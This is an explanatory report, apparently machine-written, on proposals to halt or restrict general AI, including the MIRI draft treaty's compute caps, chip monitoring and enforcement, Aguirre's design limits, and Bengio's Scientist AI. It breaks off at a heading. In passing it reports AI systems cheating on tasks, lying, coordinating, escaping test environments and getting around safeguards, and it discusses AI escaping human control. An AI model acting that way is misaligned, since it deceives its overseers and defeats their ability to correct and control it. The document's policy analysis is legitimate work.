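# Proposals to Halt or Restrict General AI, and Whether Political Support for Them Can Last

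## What is being proposed, and the terms of the debate

General AI means AI that can do almost any kind of mental work, unlike a program built for one job such as reading number plates. Since 2023, campaigners, researchers, legislators and some heads of AI companies have asked governments to stop its development, slow it, or confine it to limited uses. They fear harms ranging from mass unemployment to a loss of human control over the systems and, at worst, human extinction. They disagree on how much to forbid and for how long. Opponents answer that restrictions would forfeit large benefits or give the lead to whoever ignores them. Much of the debate is about whether restrictions would last once governments had adopted them.

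### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at about human level across all or nearly all cognitive work. It would be like a remote employee who could handle a firm's accounts one week, a contract dispute the next and a software fault after that, each about as well as a competent professional. Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, is AI substantially better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Chess programs already beat every human player at chess, and a superintelligence would have that kind of lead in medical research, military planning and persuasion as well.

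These terms are hard to define in a law or treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from US Senator Bernie Sanders and US Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, uses a much lower threshold. It would cover any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks. An AI that only matches humans is an AGI, so the bill covers more than its title suggests. It may even cover a model already released. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested might be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent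 AI* (2026). President Trump has made the meaning of "superintelligence" less clear by preferring it as a name for AI in general, because he says "artificial" makes it sound fake, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change as better ones are released. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023 and is now far behind it.

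Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, each one an addition or a multiplication). Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A person doing one operation a second would need more than a hundred million billion years to do that many. People who want to regulate AI favour this measure because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can in principle find and count.

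Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. A fixed limit on training compute therefore becomes less restrictive as methods improve, just as a fixed petrol ration lets people drive further as engines improve.

### The proposals, from mildest to most severe

**Limits on use.** The mildest proposals let general AI development continue and forbid particular applications or designs. A treaty against autonomous weapons, for example, would bind states indefinitely but let companies go on training models as before. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), endorsed by trade unions, religious groups and AI campaigns, includes several such limits. Its text, as given on the campaign page Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, rules out systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown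 or control weapons of mass destruction. These limits would apply to every developer and have no expiry date.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a training run needs permission or is banned. In practice, it restricts only the few companies and governments with enough chips to exceed it, and everyone else can keep using existing models. The threshold stays in force until officials change it. The draft halt agreement by Scher and colleagues would require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP and forbid those above 10²⁴, though both figures could be revised. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) is a cruder measure that would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws that safeguard the public from AI.

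**A timed slowdown** would have developers stop or slow down until a date, or until someone meets a condition that looks achievable soon. The model is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months while the labs and outside experts wrote shared safety rules. Sanders and Casar's bill includes a pause with no end date, which would last until a new federal agency was running and had set rules for advanced AI. If Congress never funded the agency, the pause would become a halt without anyone having voted for one. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a petition led by online video makers, asks for a "global slowdown through international agreements" but doesn't say how long it should last.

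An **open-ended halt** lasts until certain conditions are met, however long that takes. The best-known proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until most scientists agreed that it could be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported going ahead. The prohibition would apply to everyone. The statement does not name an enforcer, set a threshold, or say who would judge when scientists agree.

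The statement is so short that it could support very different policies. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* interprets it as, roughly, a ban on any step with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence, which would allow most current AI work to continue. Scher and colleagues present their draft agreement as an example of how the same prohibition could work in practice, but it would forbid new training runs even a quarter the size of the one behind DeepSeek-R1. They think the halt might have to last decades.

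**A permanent ban.** A bill from Sanders and Casar would forbid any person or entity to develop or deploy superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what they call the "corporate death penalty" for companies. The ban would last until repealed. Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans. Scher and colleagues describe current models as prone to lying to users, so the bill, read literally, would ban products already in daily use. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill that would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligence.

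This ranking is rough because it mixes how much a proposal forbids with how long the prohibition lasts. A permanent ban on superintelligence, if legislators defined the term narrowly, would barely affect companies until they came close to building one, while a six-month halt to frontier development would interrupt current work. Campaigners also combine the levels. The Pro-Human Declaration, for example, includes both limits on design and a prohibition of superintelligence on nearly the same conditions as the Statement.

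### From Joy's essay to the bills of 2026

The argument for giving up a technology before anyone has built it is older than today's AI. In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, made it in a *Wired* magazine article, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three could produce things that copy themselves and spread, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information, while Joy expected that knowledge alone would be enough to misuse the newer technologies. He considered and rejected escape into space and defensive shields, and settled on what he called relinquishment: "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous", by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

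Joy cited weapons control as evidence that this was possible. The United States had unconditionally given up developing biological weapons, and treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. But the United Nations never adopted the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have placed nuclear weapons work under an international agency. Joy thought his own case was harder than the nuclear one, because nuclear work had divided fairly well into civilian and military parts and radioactivity was easy to measure. Robotics and genetics were commercial from the start, and he argued that compliance gets harder to check the more the forbidden work resembles the permitted work. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) that the technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible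 oversight were the better course. People still disagree in much the same way about whether to give up such technologies or oversee them.

The pause letter of 22 March 2023 brought the question to a wide public. Its signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause binding on all the important developers, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. They cited restraint over human cloning and changes to the human germline as precedents. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, soon clarified in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it sought no ban on AI research in general or on systems already on the market.

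The letter drew 31,810 signatures, but no pause followed. *I used to work at Google and now I'm an AI researcher*, an article in The Conversation, supported the idea but reported no sign of the industry slowing. It cited a Microsoft executive who had reportedly described "very, very high" pressure from the chief executive to get new models to the public. Some companies did make conditional promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Anthropic's 2023 promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind, and similar words from OpenAI and Meta in 2025. An obvious weakness of such promises is that the company making them also decides when the conditions apply.

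In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a ban on superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch of its Statement on Superintelligence on October 22, with backers including the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories within weeks and called them the broadest group yet behind an open letter on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute has since listed 134,015. The count is weak evidence of wider public opinion, since anyone who likes the idea can sign. The signatories' political range is more useful evidence, because it suggests that support is not limited to one party.

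In 2026 the debate reached legislatures and the United Nations. Employees of AI companies published their own open letter in July. Sanders announced his bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, and Axios described him as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Sobel's bill followed in London on 8 September. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote in support, but the government declined to back it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* for the Associated Press, reported that the American bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The British one is a private member's bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes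 that such bills very rarely become law.

Heads of government took a softer position in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September. The declaration describes frontier AI as both a powerful benefit and a serious risk to safety and security, and points to systems that had got around the safeguards in their own tests. Twenty-two countries adopted it, according to *Statement* (2026) by Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute. He was responding to a week in which the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called for "responsible pacing" and Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

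Two days after the declaration, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who head the two companies, spoke to the UN Security Council. Amodei told it that badly managed AI could endanger humanity as a whole, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The two men asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, but not for any ban. Aguirre welcomed the talk of pacing but wanted licensing, criminal liability for executives and a halt to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own more capable successors. By November governments sounded warmer towards the technology. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) affirms a shared interest in building advanced AI that is safe and widely available.

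### Adoption and durability

Nearly all of this activity concerns adoption, meaning whether enough people with enough power will agree to a restraint in the first place. Whether a restraint would last is a separate question. Scher and colleagues distinguish the two when they assess their own draft, conceding that the political will for it does not yet exist and that advances in AI could make it less effective after it came into force. A restraint can fail in that second way without anyone breaking it. If governments capped training at 10²⁴ FLOP and methods kept improving, every developer could obey the law while models under the cap grew steadily more dangerous. A restraint can also lose political support. A twenty-year halt would have to survive five American presidential elections and any changes of leadership in Beijing. Petitions and parliamentary votes measure support at one moment,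 usually soon after an alarming event, and don't show whether it would outlast a long period without such events or a rival's sudden gain. The 2023 letter cannot settle the question either, because nobody adopted the pause it proposed. Evidence on durability has to come instead from the rate at which algorithms improve, the incentives of rival states, and the record of older bans and treaties.

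## The case for an open-ended international halt

The most detailed case for stopping AI development with no end date comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. In November 2025, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of its technical governance team published a draft agreement to show what a worldwide halt would take. They argue for a halt on the grounds that superintelligence may escape human control, that nobody yet knows how to prevent this, that nobody can tell beforehand which training run will be the dangerous one, and that a country that stops alone only gives up its lead to the next developer.

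### The four premises

Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive the wars, mass unemployment or engineered diseases that powerful AI might bring. They worry more about systems that stop being passive tools and act on their own goals. Such a system might kill people deliberately, for instance to keep them from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that does not include human survival.

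The second premise concerns alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. An automated process shapes a modern model's behaviour by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can look through them to find the model's goals or type in better ones. The four authors point out that developers still fail at much easier problems. Users can trick frontier models into giving answers that the companies tried to block, and models cheat on their tasks despite efforts to stop them. These failures are good evidence that alignment methods are immature today, but weaker evidence that they will still be immature when superintelligence arrives. The authors base that prediction on a further claim, that the hardest problems will show up only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

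The authors would prefer that governments forbid only dangerous models, but they think no one can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do, so they want a limit with a wide margin. They also want it early, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train its successors, which takes much more intrusive monitoring. In August 2025 the authors judged that existing models could not obviously do much to speed the creation of superintelligence. More than a year has passed, and models have improved a great deal. If that judgement no longer holds, their reasoning calls for controls on running existing models, which the draft mostly leaves unrestricted.

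For the fourth premise, their rough estimate is that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. If the United States and China paused together, without enforcement elsewhere, the next country might catch up in a couple of years. On these estimates, the halt has to cover every country.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill us all. Scher and colleagues cite the book but base their proposal on a weaker claim, that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They note that governments already take strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

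### How likely experts think catastrophe is

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of researchers, conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean was higher because a minority gave much higher estimates. The 10% in the MIRI argument falls between the two, so it is higher than the typical researcher's estimate but not extreme.

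Well-known individuals tend to give higher estimates. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a 10–25% chance of something going badly wrong on the scale of civilisation. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some later estimates. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, thinks there is more than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, says about 50% and gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These figures cannot be averaged, because they cover different outcomes over different periods and Williams's is conditional.

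They also come from people who chose to speak up, which can make a large difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when organisers put a version of the 2023 question to an audience at Harvard before a talk, the mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. The wording differed slightly and two years had passed, but much of the gap probably reflects who attends such an event.

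In the newest survey, which covers policy instead of probability, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026). This is striking because their own work would be the first to stop. However, the figure combines researchers who want to slow development with those who want to stop it, so it cannot show that a majority would back an open-ended halt.

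All of these numbers are judgements, and no one has a method for calculating the true one. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, contrasts this with 1945 in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. Some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the first atomic test might set the atmosphere alight, but they calculated that the danger was extraordinarily small and went ahead. Nobody has done an equivalent calculation for superintelligence. Browne takes this as a reason to stop, and it is a fairly good one for anyone who thinks the risk is within the range that researchers give. It has much less force for someone who thinks the risk is one in a million, and a survey of opinion is unlikely to change that person's mind.

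### What the MIRI agreement would do

An Executive Council would govern the agreement and act only by consensus, with the United States and China as its first two members. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body would set the detailed rules and coordinate inspections, and either country could veto its decisions. The consensus requirement is meant to protect the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. It could also weaken them, because a fixed compute limit loosens about threefold a year by the proposal's estimates, and either country could refuse to update it. The head of the technical body could tighten the limit in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries agreed to keep it.

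The main limit is on training. Developers could freely train models using less than 10²² FLOP. Above that level, they would have to submit their code and data for review, use only approved methods, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the agreement would ban training, with exemptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars. A lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. The table compares these limits with estimates for some well-known models.

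| Limit or model | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with the ban on new models |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring begins | 10²² | One hundredth |
| Ban on further training of existing models | 10²³ | One tenth |
| Ban on training new models | 10²⁴ | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 times |
| gpt-oss-120B | about 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 times |
| GPT-4 | more than 10²⁵ | More than 10 times |

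Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed ceiling. About 30 of those had used more than ten times the permitted compute, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, and GPT-4 was the first of them. The agreement would let people keep using all these models. Companies have released many of them for anyone to download, so a ban on using them would be unenforceable anyway. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low to leave room for improvements in method that the agreement fails to prevent. As a precedent they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of warships they had already built.

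Limits on training would achieve little without control of the chips. The draft measures chips against Nvidia's H100, a processor designed for AI. Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has, so the rule would affect hardly any private individuals. Owners would keep their chips and could use them for permitted work, such as running existing models. The threshold is 16 because that many H100s would take about a week to reach the level of training at which monitoring begins and two years to reach the banned level. A data centre with 100,000 of them could reach the banned level in under three hours. Monthly inspections would be too infrequent to catch this, so the draft requires continuous monitoring at the large sites.

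The draft acknowledges that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but includes restrictions because better methods can make up for fewer chips. The agreement would restrict work on more efficient training of general models, on training spread across many small sites, and on faster AI chips. It would also forbid teaching or publishing whatever research it prohibits. Research on narrow applications, such as diagnosing disease or finding new materials, could continue. The draft's main American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. American courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional. A ban on publishing AI research would affect many more people, and someone would almost certainly challenge it in court.

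Enforcement would begin by giving a government accused of cheating five days to explain itself. The Council could then demand extra monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to bombing data centres. That member would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had gone, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Countries that had never joined would face the same treatment.

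This works better against small countries than against China and the United States, the two that matter most. Because the Council acts by consensus, either could block a finding against itself or a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory. Each government would still have its own intelligence service and its right to take Protective Actions before the Council has reviewed them. Between these two countries, then, the agreement would depend on much the same threats that each could make without it, though both would know far more about what the other was doing.

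A member could leave after giving a year's notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. The paper admits that such barriers are hard to enforce, and cites North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. It also mentions stronger options left out of the draft, such as switches that would let each superpower permanently shut down the other's chips.

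They do not expect governments to sign all this at once. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration that included a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or banks. The two governments would then add hotlines, yearly confidential reports on their most powerful systems and advance notice of large training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits, test ways of checking them and turn the results into a formal agreement. Gradual steps are more realistic but take time, and the authors also argue that delay makes a halt harder to enforce because chips spread and methods improve.

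The halt would end when AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. The proposal suggests several signs of this, including a research field with years of success at solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, and a single internationally monitored project to build it. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The proposal accepts that a five-year pause might reduce the risk a good deal, but it might also be too short, so the proposal favors preparing for a long halt that could end early. It rejects the idea that a short pause would be enough because AI could soon do the alignment research itself. Early systems might not be able to solve the problem, and more capable ones might not be safe to trust with it.

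These conditions would require researchers to prove that their methods work on systems far more capable than any they could legally build, a difficulty the draft does not resolve. Exemptions for safety work might help a little. But two reasonable governments could still disagree about whether twenty years of research on weaker models was enough, and under the consensus rule the halt would then continue.

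### Other versions of the halt

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had earlier proposed the same ceiling as the draft, 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation starting at 10²¹. A run of that size produced a considerably better model in 2025 than in 2023, so the later draft is in practice more permissive. The 2023 text is also stricter because it would forbid possessing or using systems above the ceiling, which would have made GPT-4 illegal. Its enforcement provisions are much less developed. Governments would report their own chips and promise to negotiate an agency later. They would meet at least once a year to review the ceiling, which they would be expected to lower as methods improve. The agency, which would have the most to gain from lifting the ceiling, could do so after finding "compelling evidence" that it could itself build and deploy superintelligence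 safely.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shares most of its wording with the MIRI agreement but distributes power differently. All member states would belong to an International Superintelligence Agency, whose fifteen-seat council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten countries elected for two-year terms. A majority of the council could order an inspection, so neither the United States nor China could veto inspections of its own sites. Both would therefore find this version harder to sign. The website also advises against starting with smaller steps, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand.

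Andrea Miotti, who wrote the 2023 treaty, now runs the campaign group ControlAI. His recent proposals focus on the ban and omit most of the treaty's other provisions. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), he asks the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of countries that do the same. Members would deter outsiders with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. He thinks they could check on one another because so few companies make the essential equipment. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. He expects this advantage to fade, perhaps within a few years, as AI needs fewer and smaller chips. By September, he was urging governments in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) not to wait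 for "another warning shot".

Browne likewise wants Britain to go first. This seems to conflict with the premise that a country gains little by stopping alone, though less so if the ban covers only superintelligence itself, since companies could keep developing everything short of it while diplomats worked on the other countries. But such a ban depends on someone recognising the last safe step before a company takes it. The MIRI paper argues that nobody can do that, so it proposes a compute limit that would stop frontier training immediately.

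### Whether a ban serves every state

All these plans assume that governments would want to comply once they understood the danger. Browne argues in RUSI that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that no one can control and that would take away every state's sovereignty. On this view, states would have no reason to cheat, because an uncontrollable superintelligence would give its maker nothing, whereas a nuclear weapon gives its owner power over others. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, makes the same point about North Korea, which defied the world to get nuclear weapons but has never used them, because its leaders do not want to die.

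The argument is sound if leaders are nearly sure that superintelligence would kill them. According to the same web page, the situation would be different for a government that saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Some state might be reckless enough to take that gamble. Yet the median estimate in the 2023 survey was 5%. The researchers surveyed did not say that the other 95% would bring great power to whoever built the system, but a president or general could easily read the figure that way.

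So it takes a stronger belief in the danger to keep states to a halt than to justify adopting one. A 10% risk of extinction may be more than enough reason to sign, but it does not remove the temptation to cheat, particularly for a leader who suspects that a rival is already cheating. Inspections and threats would then matter more than appeals to mutual interest. The website acknowledges this and says that members might have to use military force, even at the risk of war, against a country determined to go ahead.

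Supporters often answer that the world has managed something similar before. Miotti notes that no country has used a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. But a halt on superintelligence has to prevent anyone from building it, and by that standard the nuclear record is poor. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired the bomb after the Non-Proliferation Treaty or outside it. Scher and colleagues mention these cases themselves, and consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a full-scale nuclear war. The more modest hope expressed on the website is that a halt might last eighty years, about as long as the time since the first atomic bomb, which could be long enough.

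### The costs its authors admit

The MIRI authors acknowledge that the world would lose whatever benefits more capable general AI might have brought, for as long as the halt lasted. They point out that people would keep today's models and that developers could go on building specialised ones. This is a partial answer, since a cure that only a more general system could find would have to wait, perhaps for decades. The United States would also give up its lead, and investors would lose money. The authors offer no remedy for these losses, but they think a race would be worse.

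They respond more carefully to the objection that the agreement would help authoritarian governments by putting the world's AI chips in supervised facilities and tracking the people who know how to use them. The authors reply that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research, and that narrow powers and openness could limit abuse. Their main reply is that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might give between one and ten people unmatched power. That danger exists only if someone can make a superintelligence obey. Readers who share the authors' view that nobody can do this have little reason to fear it, though they also need no further argument for a halt. For everyone else, the reply replaces one risk of tyranny with another, and the surveillance would have to last as long as the halt.

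Inspection could also leak military and commercial secrets. Inspectors would be barred from removing data or storage devices, and sensitive sites such as military data centres would have less intrusive procedures. But the technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both Washington and Beijing, so an American company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would be showing its code to Chinese officials. Congress seems unlikely to agree to that in the current political climate.

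### Political will

The authors acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt, but they believe leaders would act if they understood the risk. MIRI's later summary adds that many policies look politically impossible until they suddenly happen, and that a crisis, a near miss or a surge in public support could lead to a halt. Miotti also concedes that Washington has very little interest in international cooperation.

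History has examples of such sudden changes, and the draft is meant to be ready if one comes. But an agreement signed during a scare would have to last through calmer years, when a new government could decide that the danger had been exaggerated. Scher and colleagues foresee a different way the agreement could fail. Leaders who suspected a secret project might have to choose between trusting the agreement to stop it and abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence first.

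## The case for keeping AI narrow and out of some kinds of work

A halt on frontier training would stop useful systems along with dangerous ones. Other proposals would let development continue but restrict what AI can do or where people may use it. Some would forbid systems that are very capable, broad and independent all at once, while others would reserve certain jobs, such as therapy or driving, for people. Both kinds would require less of governments than a worldwide halt. But the forbidden system often differs only slightly from a permitted and popular one, which makes these limits easy to weaken over time.

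### Three properties that are dangerous together

The fullest argument for limits on design is Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which treats AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system has high autonomy if it can carry out long, complicated tasks without much supervision, high generality if it can handle work that nobody specifically trained it for, and high intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best.

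Many existing systems have one or two of these properties. A self-driving car acts alone but can only drive. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but only at that task. Aguirre thinks people can manage such systems, though some will take a lot of effort. A system with all three could replace people outright and improve itself beyond anyone's control, so he wants nobody to build one until its makers can guarantee it is safe.

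His alternative is Tool AI, built to do limited tasks under human direction, without broad autonomy. He expects such tools to provide almost everything people want from AI. AlphaFold, one such tool, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that GPT-4 did. He admits that waiting has a real drawback, but points out that people can still build AGI later and may not be able to undo it once they have.

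His regulations would become stricter as a system gained more of the three properties:

| The system is strong in | Example | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | A simple image classifier | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | AlphaFold | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on use |
| Two | MuZero, a program that mastered several games | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
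| All three | Full AGI | Government approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limits on harm and a kill switch nobody can remove |
| Any, if above the compute caps | Superintelligence | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its purpose. By these definitions, the most capable agents on sale in late 2026 probably belong in the fourth row. In March 2025, Aguirre already counted GPT-4 as general and OpenAI's o3 as expert-level, and companies have since put much of their effort into autonomy. A rule meant to stop companies from building systems in that row would now have to restrict products they already sell.

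### Compute caps and liability

Aguirre would cap the computing behind any system at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the ceiling in the MIRI draft treaty. No system had reached that cap when he wrote. He would also limit the speed at which a system runs to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100 chips serving one system, to keep AI from operating too fast for people to supervise. A developer who trained a small model on a large one's output would have to count the computing behind both. Chips in large clusters would need regular permission from a remote controller to keep working.

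The United States would first pause larger training runs and could lift the pause if other countries refused to follow. Aguirre concedes that cheaper chips and better methods will make the caps harder to maintain.

He does not expect caps this high to prevent AGI, so he also proposes strict liability. In most American lawsuits over AI, an injured person would have to show that the developer was at fault. Under his plan, the makers and operators of a system with all three properties would pay for any harm it caused, however careful they had been, as companies that transport explosives do. Victims could sue every responsible company, and executives could face criminal penalties for the worst negligence. Developers could return to ordinary liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or safe, or that it used less than a tenth of the permitted computing.

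Legislators could do this quickly, whereas the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. Liability might also outlast a burst of public concern, because a company would face the cost every day it operated the system. But a court can only take what a company has, which would be little use after a catastrophe. Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong tool for preventing harm on that scale and wants licensing instead. The exemption for smaller systems is another weakness, because a system with all three properties could qualify for it, especially as methods improve.

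### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio proposes building AI that is intelligent and general but is not an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI can escape human control only if it has intelligence, goals, and the means to act in the world. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would have no goals, and its only action would be to answer questions with probabilities.

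Ordinary language models learn to imitate what people write, so if many web pages call a drug safe, a model learns to produce similar sentences. A Scientist AI would instead record who made the claim and when, and treat the drug's actual safety as an unknown to estimate from all the evidence. Its training would never reward it for what happened after it gave an answer, so it would have no incentive to distort the answer to bring about some result. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio hypothesized that rewarding agents for the results of their answers, together with training them to imitate people who have goals of their own, may explain why agents had recently escaped their test environments and cheated on tasks.

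Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a mathematical argument for the design. They prove, under stated assumptions, that

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Here P(dangerous) is the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among candidates that score equally well in training, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. For illustration, if one candidate in a billion were dangerous and training made such candidates a thousand times more likely, the risk would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R and C should both be small but does not measure them for a working system. It also specifies what the step that sorts claims from facts must do, but does not supply a finished method.

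People who want an AI to get things done could still connect the predictor to separate software that acts. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), the software proposes installing a patch, and the predictor forecasts the consequences before anything happens. This could make agents safer, and it is one of the uses Bengio intends. But it also shows how easily someone could turn the predictor into an agent. The 2025 paper acknowledges that a user could repeatedly ask a Scientist AI what an agent would do next and have a program carry out each answer. The proof does not cover the safety of agents built this way, so the design could support a law against dangerous agents but could not replace one. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, started in June 2025 with $40 million. That is tiny compared with the spending of the companies it hopes to redirect.

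### AI services

Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, doubts that general agents are needed. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future in which many specialised services together do everything people expect of a superintelligence. One service translates, another designs machine parts, and others build new services when people want them. Agents would be one product among many. Drexler argues that a general agent would offer customers nothing compelling beyond these services, and that competition gives organisations little reason to hand over strategic decisions.

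Drexler's case is partly a forecast that the market itself will favour limited systems, so it depends less on law than Aguirre's plan does. The newsletter Import AI (2026) credits him with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter powerful AI as a set of services. The forecast has held up less well on agents, because the leading companies now sell general models that carry out long tasks on their own. General agents also have an obvious customer in anyone who wants to tell a machine to make money and then leave it alone. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler still maintains that people can steer even superintelligent capabilities through structured workflows, without autonomous agents. That may be possible, but for his forecast to hold, buyers would also have to prefer such workflows to agents.

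### Jobs reserved for people

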